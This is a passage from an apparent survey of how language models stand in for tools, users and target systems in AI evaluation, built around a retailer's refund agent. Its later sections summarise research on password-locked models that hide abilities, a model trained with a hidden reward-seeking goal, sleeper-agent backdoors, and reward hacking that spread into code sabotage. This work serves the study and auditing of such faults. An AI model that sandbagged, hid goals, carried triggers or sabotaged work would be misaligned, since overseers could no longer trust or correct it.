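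GLM-5 shows why replies and state need separate scores. On those 300 calls, it wrote the correct reply 81.7% of the time but the correct state only 21.3% of the time. An agent that reads "refund completed" has no reason to suspect that the refund wasn't recorded. The error appears only if a later call depends on the missing change.

In the harder cases, with three or more changes, the models were especially likely to omit newly created records. The new record was missing from 68 to 79% of their wrong answers to calls that should have created one. For the retailer, such a record might be the log entry for a refund. If the agent later checks the log, finds nothing and pays again, the test will report a double refund that the real software would have prevented.

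However, exact matching makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. About a quarter of the wrong states with three or more changes involved a value that exists only once the code runs, such as a timestamp. In one case, Qwen3.5 found all five changes but failed because it got the time wrong by 34 seconds, which would not have changed any refund. Counting every such case as correct would still leave GPT-5.4 wrong on about 145 of the 250 harder states (58%), down from 202.

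The number of changes is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Several models did better at seven changes than at five, because many of the larger updates repeat one pattern, such as marking ten consecutive dates as unavailable. No model got more than 4% right at five changes, where the updates were more varied.

### Working out the state from the history

Liu and colleagues gave the models the current state, but in most simulated tests the model has only the history. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tests this harder version. In each of its 1,632 items, a model sees a series of earlier actions and replies, then one last action, and must predict the next reply. The items cover code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. As before, the correct answers come from running the action, although for 955 items the action runs on simulators that Saban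 and colleagues wrote. A program marks the clear cases, and a language model judges the rest.

None of the 20 models tested solved half of the items. GPT-6 Astra came first with 49.57%, far ahead of Grok 4.6 with 28.13% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 26.35%. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of the items, nearly always because of safeguards against cyberattacks, and each refusal counted as a failure. There were 631 items that no model solved.

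The average score was 43.49% when the last action changed nothing, about 27% when it changed only objects that it named, and 5.10% when it also changed objects that it did not name. The low score in the last group is weaker evidence than it seems of the problem that Liu and colleagues found. Of the 977 items in that group, 945 are long audits that the benchmark's builders placed there by definition, without measuring what the action changed. Only 24 items in the group have a measured label, and the models solved 51.88% of those.

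The low score therefore mostly reflects how hard the audits are. In one audit, the model must work out which of a series of requests a system should allow. The answer depends on a number that earlier actions set or changed 49 times over 720 turns but never displayed. For the first request, GPT-6 Astra worked out the correct value, 89. Grok 4.6 got 262, then applied every rule correctly to that wrong number. A model also fails an audit if a single value in its long answer is wrong. If a model had an independent 95% chance of getting each value right, it would get all 30 values in a list right only 21% of the time.

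Most tests of agents are much shorter than this. The tasks in OccuBench take about 16 calls, and a refund conversation might take fewer. The average score was 42.3% when the deciding event was at most 40 turns back, and GPT-6 Astra reached 73.5%. But a simulator that was right 73.5% of the time at each of 16 steps, with independent errors, would complete fewer than one run in 100 without a mistake. The simulation lemma would then guarantee almost nothing about the final success rate.

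A simulator would probably make fewer mistakes in a real test, because Saban and colleagues removed items that a model could solve by a shortcut or without the relevant history. They also tested only single steps after a correct history and never put an agent in the simulated environments. A low per-item score therefore doesn't show by itself that a simulator ranks agents wrongly. Some mistakes don't change the outcome, and others hurt all agents about equally.

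All four authors work for Patronus AI, which sells its own world model. There is little sign that they favoured it, since it scored 5.21% and came 19th.

### Exchanging one simulator for another

Hu and colleagues examined rankings by having eight agents attempt the OccuBench tasks three times, with a different language model simulating the tools each time.

| Agent | Tools played by Gemini 3 Flash | By Qwen 3.5 Plus | By GPT-5.2 |
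|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 74.3% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 68.6% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 66.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9% | 61.8% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 65.2% | 29.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 52.4% | 23.0% |
| GLM-5 | 62.6% | 64.1% | 23.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| Average | 67.9% | 63.4% | 29.3% |

With eight agents compared in 28 pairs, the simulators Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus agreed on the better agent in 24. Hu and colleagues conclude that a capable simulator gives reliable rankings, and they describe the four disagreements as small gaps between agents in the middle of the table. At least one gap was larger than this suggests. Kimi K2.5 beat MiniMax M2.7 by 10.2 points (about three standard errors) with one simulator and lost by 2.3 points with the other.

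GPT-5.2 was the best agent and the worst simulator. One of its failures is close to the retailer's own problem. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had to process the return of a damaged product containing a lithium battery:

1. It looked up the order. Both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 replied that the shop had delivered the product on 10 November 2023 and accepted returns for 30 days.
2. It submitted the safety form for the battery. Both simulators accepted it.
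3. It asked the tool to authorise the return. Gemini 3 Flash issued a return code, and the agent passed. GPT-5.2 replied "Return window expired", and the agent failed.

GPT-5.2 had compared the delivery date with a date in 2026. The task contained no instruction to make this check, so the agent failed because of a rule that the simulator had added. (The agent also requested different amounts, 899.99 and 499.99 dollars, but the error message concerned only the date.)

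A language model might add a rule against late returns because many real shops refuse them. The rule could do the retailer more harm by making the agent look better than it is. Suppose the real refund tool pays whatever the agent requests, and the agent often forgets to check the deadline. A simulated tool that rejects late returns on its own would prevent the wrongful refunds that the test is supposed to count.

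In a second case, GPT-5.2 invented two empty rooms in an emergency department. The agent put a patient in one of them, although the task required the room that another patient had just left. In a third case, the agent asked for staff of tier 3 or above, and the simulator's list left out the right specialist, who was tier 2. Hu and colleagues present this as a dropped entity, but the list looks correct given what the agent asked for.

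Invented refusals seem rare on any single call. Saban and colleagues found that models predicted an error in only 1.21% of cases where the action should have succeeded. At that rate, about 18% of runs with 16 such cases would contain at least one invented refusal if these errors were independent.

The swap also shows that rank agreement can miss a large change in success rates. GPT-5.2 agreed with Gemini 3 Flash on 21 of the 28 pairs, with one tie, only three fewer than Qwen 3.5 Plus did. The average success rate fell by more than half, a much clearer warning. Part of the fall may come from the choice of tasks rather than from how well GPT-5.2 simulates the tools, because Hu and colleagues had kept only tasks that agents could solve when Gemini 3 Flash played the tools. They advise rechecking that the tasks are solvable after any change of simulator.

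The same check works for simulated people. In *GAUGE* (2026), replacing the model that played the customers lowered an agent's average score from 0.32 to 0.21.

### When two simulators share an error

If two simulators share an error, it cancels when an evaluator compares their results, just as a shared bias cancels between two versions of an agent. The evaluator therefore cannot detect the error by swapping one simulator for the other, no matter how many tasks they run.

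Different language models make the same mistakes when simulating tools. In one call from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, an agent submits three valid wildlife sightings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, from three different developers, all rejected them for supposedly invalid latitudes, including 38.75 degrees. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates within one minute, although they were more than 11 days apart. In another call, four models gave a returned piece of equipment the same plausible status, which does not appear in the tool's code. Liu and colleagues attribute this to general knowledge overriding the code. Models trained on similar text will presumably make similar assumptions about how a shop or a database usually works.

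Swapping the simulator model is still worthwhile, because it takes little work and disagreement proves that at least one simulator is wrong. The evaluator should use models from different developers, compare the average scores as well as the ranking, and read some of the runs in which the outcome changed. In those runs, the evaluator can check the first reply that differs against the tool's documentation or, better, against a real call.

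### Choosing between a language model and code

An evaluator who has a tool's code and can run it safely rarely has a good reason to have a language model predict what the tool would do. Liu and colleagues gave models the code, and most of the states the models predicted were still wrong.

When a tool's code is unavailable, a language model will often suffice as a stand-in if the runs are short and the agent mainly looks things up, or if a developer wants to see whether the agent takes sensible steps in a sensible order. It is also a reasonable way to compare agents that differ a lot. It is a poor choice for measuring a failure rate, and for any test in which the scorer reads the final state or a later step depends on an earlier change. Code is the better way to track balances, stock, permissions and usage limits.

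A simulator can also combine a language model with code. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a language model wrote some of the content in advance, such as the names of chat groups, and code handled every change during the test. The retailer could let a language model write the emails and product descriptions that its agent reads, and keep the orders, deadlines and payments in a database.

The retailer should compare some of the replies from whichever simulator it builds with those of the real refund tool, including replies to invalid requests. Wang and colleagues' sample of 50 calls is a realistic size, but even if all 50 replies matched, the simulator could still be wrong on up to about 6% of such calls.

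## Language models standing in for users

The real refund tool returns one reply to a given call, so the retailer can compare the simulated tool's reply with it. A user simulator is a language model that plays the human in a test conversation. It has no single correct next message to match, because a customer could sensibly say many different things. Evaluators therefore have to compare many simulated conversations with many real ones.

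### How a simulated customer works

τ-bench gives its simulated customer a private instruction containing a goal and often a persona, a short description of the customer's character. *Lost in Simulation* reprints one task in which the customer, Yusuf Rossi, wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, he wants to exchange only the thermostat. His persona is that he is detail-oriented and wants to deal with everything in one go.

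The simulator writes a message, the agent answers, and the simulator reads the whole conversation before it writes again. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, describe a user simulator as a model of the probability

$$P(u_t\mid u_1,a_1,\dots,u_{t-1},a_{t-1};C),$$

where $u_t$ is the user's next message, the $a$'s are the agent's earlier replies, and $C$ is the context that only the user knows, such as the goal. The simulator also decides when to stop. In τ-bench, it ends the conversation by writing a stop marker when it considers the task finished.

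The scorer can't distinguish the simulated user's mistakes from the agent's. If the simulated Yusuf doesn't mention the thermostat, the agent won't exchange it and will fail the task, because the database will lack an exchange that the scorer expects. *Lost in Simulation* examined 45 failed simulated conversations and found that the simulated user alone was at fault in 40% of them and the agent alone in 48.9%. τ-bench counted all 45 as the agent's failures.

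Real customers make mistakes too. In 45 failed conversations with people, on tasks of matching difficulty, the person alone was at fault in 62.2% and the agent in 24.5%, so a simulated customer that never made a mistake would be unrealistic. But an engineer who wants to improve the agent should first read the failed conversations and set aside those in which the customer forgot part of the request.

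### The same tasks with people

*Lost in Simulation* used GPT-4o as the agent throughout. Across all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a retailer required a success rate of 70%, the agent would fail with two of these customers and pass with the other two. The largest difference, almost 9 points, is about three standard errors. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing the customer, or it may have seen the tasks during training.

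The comparison with people used 18 of the tasks, three from each of the six difficulty levels, with the names and personas removed. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four tasks. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age groups. Those in the other three countries were all aged 18 to 34. Each group had about 40 people, except the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers, which had 22.

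With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 50% with simulated customers. The two rates differed more within individual difficulty levels, by a weighted average of 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, which the agent never completed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

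Unlucky simulated runs probably explain part of the first result, but not the second. The agent averaged about 68% over all retail tasks, so tasks that scored 60% in five runs should, if anything, score slightly higher when repeated. But each level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
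| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| aged 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| aged 55 or over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| aged 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| aged 55 or over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

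The simulated success rate of 50% is almost right for the first group but more than 10 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference between the two dialect groups remained significant after the study controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap grew from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest. The differences between countries could be due to chance. Because the American groups differed in both race and dialect, the study can't show that dialect itself caused the agent's failures. A retailer that tested only with simulated customers would miss this gap.

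### Too polite, too complete and too cooperative

In a larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (March 2026) compared 31 language models with people in the role of the customer. The 451 human participants played customers across all 165 of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with three conversations per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers examined whether simulated customers behave like people and judge the agent as people do, and whether the benchmark's automatic score can replace human feedback.

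To compare behaviour, they counted features such as polite words, very short messages and expressions of doubt. If a feature has the value $M$ for a simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100.$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of about 48 for politeness. Zhou and colleagues combined four groups of such features with the calibration error and the agreement in ratings into one index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Generally stronger models did not necessarily simulate customers better. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, well below the small model Qwen2.5-7B at 69.5.

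Simulated customers also vary their messages too little and volunteer too much information. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of messages written by people. In one task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person playing him typed only the name and postcode, and needed eight turns in all. GPT-4o explained everything in full sentences and finished in three turns.

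Simulated users are also easy to deal with when something goes wrong. In an airline task, the agent found a booking for a different route from the one the customer had described. The person playing the customer kept repeating that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, in the same role, apologised, admitted that it did not know which booking was right, and told the agent to add three bags to the one it had found.

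Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put the agent in an "easy mode". The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people but in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models produced success rates above the human one, while four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people or play characters produced rates below it. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to poor instruction-following rather than realism. One of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent, which left the real agent little chance of succeeding.

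The human side of the comparison also has a weakness, because the participants were paid to act out somebody else's request and may have been less persistent than people who want their own money back.

### Judging the agent

A simulated customer can also rate the agent after the conversation. Zhou and colleagues surveyed people and compared their answers in detail with GPT-5.1's answers to the same questions about the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher than people rated theirs on a five-point scale. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

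One reason may be that a written conversation doesn't clearly show how the customer felt. Meshi and colleagues asked shoppers to rate their own satisfaction after talking to a shopping assistant, then had a language model and outside readers rate it from the text. The shoppers' own ratings had a Kendall correlation of 0.165 with the model's and 0.155 with the outside readers'. The model and the outside readers agreed much more closely (0.579). An evaluator who checks a model's ratings only against those of outside readers could therefore wrongly conclude that the model measures satisfaction well.

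The benchmark's automatic score also differed from the judgments of the people in the conversations. They called 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were nearly the same whether the agent had passed or failed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that pass-or-fail scores can't replace human feedback.

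Customer ratings can also miss errors that matter just as much to the retailer. A customer who receives a forbidden refund will probably call the conversation a success, and only a check against the shop's rules will reveal the error. Some of the apparent disagreement between customers and the automatic score may also come from correct refusals, which leave the customer without the requested result. When people reported that a policy had prevented success, the automatic score still passed the agent in 81% of cases. The retailer needs the automatic check to count wrongful refunds, and a survey of real customers to find out whether they would use the agent again.

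### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is to describe the simulator's faults in its prompt. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for humans. But expressions of uncertainty, which had been about right at 7%, rose to 13%. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

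*Lost in Simulation* tried a smaller change, telling the simulator to use polite words at most once or twice per conversation. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but using a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi raised it for Kenyan participants by 8.6. Each test re-sorted the 18 tasks into difficulty levels after five more runs, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

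A more elaborate remedy is to base the simulated user on real conversations. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine assistants for mathematics tutoring or document writing. GPT-4o turned each conversation into a profile of the user, with details such as what they already understood, how long their messages were and how often they asked for clarification. GPT-4o then played that user with the profile in its prompt, and rated the assistant afterwards.

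Dou and colleagues divided the conversations into 27 groups by assistant and by difficulty or document type, and compared the groups' average ratings with those from people. With the best profile for each task, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. Even a perfect simulator might not reach 1, because GPT-4o's ratings of the real conversations correlated with people's at only 0.83 in tutoring and 0.89 in writing. If these are the highest attainable correlations, the profiles closed about three quarters of the gap in tutoring and just under half in writing. A simulated tutoring conversation cost $0.09, compared with $5.33 for a real one.

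These gains may be larger than a developer would get with a new assistant. GPT-4o wrote each profile from the same conversation, with the same assistant, that the simulator had to reproduce. The profile covers how the user expressed emotions such as frustration, which depends partly on how well the assistant did, so it may partly reveal the assistant's performance to the simulator. In writing tasks, telling the simulator only how long the real user's messages had been gave a correlation of 0.71, as high as with the full profile.

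Meshi and colleagues had 897 people shop for clothes in 4,146 conversations, most with a good assistant and about a fifth with one deliberately made unhelpful and confusing. A simulator given only conversations with the good assistant then has to talk to the bad one. This tests whether the simulator reacts as people do to an unfamiliar agent, as it would need to when a retailer tests a new one.

*ConvApparel* (2026) compares three user simulators based on Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which included an instruction to quit if it became too annoyed. The second also received the three most similar real conversations as examples before each message. The third was trained further on the real conversations. According to Meshi and Goldman's summary of the paper, the first was unnaturally polite and patient with a bad assistant, while the other two became more frustrated and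 rejected more of its suggestions.

Meshi and colleagues report the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between simulated and real shoppers for 11 features of the conversations, such as the number of turns and the share of suggestions accepted. With the unfamiliar bad assistant, the distance averages 0.34 for the simulator with only a prompt, 0.22 for the one with examples and 0.12 for the trained one. Two groups of people who used the good assistant differed by 0.04. If 0.04 is taken as the best possible value, the examples closed about 40% of the gap and the training about 70%.

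A simulator trained on the full data, which included the bad assistant, averaged 0.18 with that assistant, worse than the simulator trained without it. More relevant data should not make a simulator less accurate, so differences of this size may come from chance in the training. Meshi and colleagues also tested only one kind of bad assistant, and a retailer's new agent could be bad in another way.

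### Similar messages and similar scores

All these remedies are meant to make simulated users more like people. Zhou and colleagues' results give little support to the hope that this will also make the agent's scores more accurate. In the table below, the behaviour score is the average of their four groups of features.

| Customer played by | Behaviour, 0 to 100 | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
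| People, compared with other people | 92 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 8.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49 | 8.1 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much less like a person than GPT-5.1 did, but its success rates were as close to the human ones as another group of people's would be. Across all 31 simulators, the Spearman correlation between human-like behaviour and low calibration error is about 0.13, which could easily be chance. Most of the calibration errors are only a few points apart, though, so a moderate relation might be hard to detect. Kim and colleagues' results with five simulated coding users had suggested that evaluators could at least rule out a simulator with a low realism score. On τ-bench, that rule would have excluded the simulator with the best-calibrated success rates of the 31.

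Dou and colleagues found the same problem when they made the simulator's messages more realistic. In document writing, people's messages averaged 32.6 words, while messages from the simulator with a full profile averaged 58.2. A length limit brought the simulator's average down to 28.8, but the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.64. With only 27 groups, that drop might be chance, but the correlation clearly did not improve.

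Agreement also depends on which scores the evaluator compares. In tutoring, the best profile raised the correlation over the 27 groups but lowered it from 0.97 to 0.88 over the nine assistants as a whole. A developer who only wanted to choose a tutor would have done at least as well without the profiles. In writing, the correlation over the nine assistants was only 0.37 with the full profile. People had rated seven of the nine between 8.45 and 8.82 out of 10, so there was little real difference in rank to reproduce.

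A simulator's scores can also match people's when its messages are easy to recognise as simulated. Meshi and colleagues trained a classifier that identified the simulated shoppers with 99% accuracy, and a much simpler one that counted only words and word pairs reached 92%. With the unfamiliar bad assistant, their trained simulator still accepted suggestions almost exactly as often as people did. The distance on that measure was 0.015, compared with 0.095 between the two groups of people with the good assistant.

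Neither study of τ-bench tested several agents with both people and simulated customers, so the studies show how far off a success rate can be, but not whether relying on simulated customers would lead the retailer to choose the worse agent. The retailer can test that by having people and simulated customers attempt the same refund tasks with two existing versions of its agent.

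## Models tested or consulted in place of the AI system itself

Both versions of the refund agent in such a trial already exist. If the retailer uses them to predict how a third version will behave, they become proxy models, and the retailer has to assume that the third version resembles them. Evaluators can also test a deliberately altered copy of a system, or predict its answers with a statistical model.

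### Smaller and earlier models

To predict a large model, a developer can train several small ones by the same method, measure each of them and extend the curve. For the loss $L$, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, the usual curve is

$$L(C)=aC^{-b}+c,$$

where $C$ is the amount of computing used in training and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a well-known success. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of its computing.

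Success on a whole task is harder to extrapolate. Suppose an agent must get ten steps right to complete a refund. A small model that gets 70% of steps right completes only 2.8% of refunds, while one that gets 90% right completes 35%, and one that gets 98% right completes 82%. A retailer that tested only the small model would see almost every refund fail, and could easily conclude that a larger model would fail too. Scoring each step separately would give a better forecast.

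A trend can also reverse. The hindsight neglect task tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it turned out. Accuracy on this task fell as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Size also matters more for some abilities than for others. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 language models and found that knowledge depended mostly on size. Logical reasoning and the understanding of other people's minds improved in models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. An evaluator who extrapolates from small models that don't reason this way could underestimate a large model that does.

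Evaluators extend trends over time in the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of cyber task, in hours of expert work, that the best models complete 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, but the next two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both performed far above the trend. The estimate's stability therefore did not show that later models would follow it. AISI says its trend curve is not a prediction.

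### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Even two checkpoints of the same model can give different results. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model has to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network without active defenders. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier one had never done.

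Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. The exact 95% interval is about 7 to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and 26 to 88% for the newer one. If the two were equally good, dividing the nine successes at random among the 20 attempts would produce a gap at least this large 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes to differ from the earlier one's 3 in 10 at the usual 5% significance level. If the true rates were 30 and 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

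Small samples are much better at showing that something is possible. A single completed attack proves that the model can carry it out, at least on that network. Failures are weaker evidence, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row. AISI was careful not to read too much into the earlier checkpoint's failure on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary computer network in front of the equipment, so its failure was little evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

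Other tests suggest that the two checkpoints differ. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. It describes the version that Anthropic gave to partner companies in April as much stronger than the early checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, some commentators concluded that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 because they relied on comparisons that used either the early checkpoint or benchmarks on which both models were already close to the maximum score.

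A test report should therefore name the exact checkpoint. The retailer should also repeat at least part of its test on the version it will launch, especially if an earlier version passed because it failed to do something harmful.

### Versions without safeguards

When a model refuses a request, the evaluator doesn't learn whether the model could have fulfilled it. In Saban and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26% overall but about 45% on the items it did not refuse. Evaluators who want to know what someone determined to misuse the model could achieve therefore test a version without refusals or filters. Some also train the model on the harmful task.

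Anyone can retrain a model once its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tested a version it had trained to do as well as possible on dangerous biology and cybersecurity tasks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

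The argument treats the altered model's score as an upper bound on what a misuser could get. Let $S(m)$ be the score that a method $m$ of retraining and prompting gets out of the model, $\mathcal E$ the methods that the evaluator tried and $\mathcal M$ those open to the misuser. The bound holds if

$$\max_{m\in\mathcal E}S(m)\;\ge\;\max_{m\in\mathcal M}S(m).$$

A test measures only what the evaluator's method gets the model to do. A better method might raise the score, so the score alone is a lower bound on what the model can do. Anyone who calls it an upper bound is judging that the evaluator has at least as much skill, data and money as any misuser.

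That judgement can be wrong. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt on its ranges. Performance was still rising at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better. Published weights also stay available while methods improve, so a bound that holds now may not hold next year. Retraining can also damage a model, making it score lower than the original. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the two versions on harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

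A model might also hide an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often restored the full ability without the password. They warn that this may be unreliable when nobody can supply good examples, which could happen if a model's hidden abilities exceed its testers' own.

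The retailer needs to know how often the normal agent approves a forbidden refund. Testing a worst-case version of the agent would not measure that, though it might show that somebody could retrain the agent to approve every refund.

### Faults planted on purpose

Researchers know exactly what there is to find in a password-locked model, but auditors of an ordinary model don't. If the auditors find nothing, they can't tell whether the model is sound or their methods are poor. Researchers therefore train faults into models on purpose and check whether auditors or automatic detectors can find them.

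In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to give whatever answers it believed the scoring system used in its training would rate highly, even when users would not want them. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three found it. The team that did not could only send the model messages, and had no access to its weights or training data.

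Three of the four teams succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 19 to 99% for the success rate. More teams would narrow the interval, but they would all be studying the same model, so their results would show nothing about other faults.

Automatic detectors have done even better on planted faults. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Anthropic's follow-up, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), showed that a simple classifier could separate the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly using the models' internal activity.

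A planted fault may be much easier to detect than one that arises by accident. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on a single narrow topic. The change in internal activity revealed the topic even when the models were reading unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed this trace. A detector that succeeds on narrowly trained models may therefore be responding to the way researchers planted the fault.

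One reply is to plant faults more realistically. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks that Anthropic uses for its real models. The model learned to cheat, and also began to sabotage code and cooperate with malicious users, which nobody had trained it to do. The set-up was still partly artificial because the researchers had supplied the information about cheating.

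Another reply is that planted faults are the only ones for which researchers know the right answer in advance. This makes them useful for comparing detectors and for finding weak ones, since there is little reason to trust a method that misses a simple planted fault. But researchers can't use the share of planted faults a detector finds to estimate the share of natural faults it would find. Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers may train a model to conceal them.

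### Predicting answers from ability and difficulty

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, predicts answers from two things: how able the test-taker is and how hard the question is. In a common version, the chance that system $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the system's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ measures how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. With $\theta=1$ and $a=1.5$, a system has an 82% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and an 18% chance for one of difficulty 2.

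An evaluator first estimates $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the answers of many earlier systems. The new system then answers just enough questions to estimate its ability, usually a few, and the formula predicts how it would do on the rest. This method assumes that the questions that were hard for earlier systems are also hard for the new one. Suppose all the old refund agents failed in long conversations. If the new agent handles long conversations well but often misreads deadlines, the formula will predict failure in the wrong conversations. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues object that the fitted numbers are hard to interpret and depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks the evaluator used.

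The ADeLe method (for "annotated demand levels") rates each question without using any system's answers to it. A language model rates the question on 18 written scales, each from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover thinking skills such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two record how unusual the question is and how much work it contains. The amount of work matters because ten easy sums in one question are harder to get entirely right than one, though they need no more mathematical ability. A separate score records how hard the answer is to guess.

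The new system answers 16,108 rated questions, and its results give a profile of its abilities on the same scales. In a simplified example with four scales, a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the question requires level 4 on the second scale and the system reaches only level 2. For actual predictions, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend a statistical model trained on the system's results to predict success from the ratings. They report that its predictions were better than those of two less transparent methods, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

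The profile also explains a predicted failure, which a single ability score cannot do. But the new system has to answer the rated questions first, so the method can't predict how a model will perform before anyone can run it. The method was also built for benchmark questions with a score for each answer. A refund conversation depends on what the customer says next, and the system may grant a wrongful refund because it gives in to pressure rather than because it lacks an ability.

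### Small models that reduce the number of checks

A predictor can save work even if its predictions aren't trusted on their own. Suppose the retailer has recorded the agent's decisions in many test cases, and a person has to check which refunds broke the rules. *CELEUS* (2026) uses a small language model to guess the result in every case, then corrects the guesses with a limited number of real checks. It is related to prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for correcting predictions that are easy to obtain.

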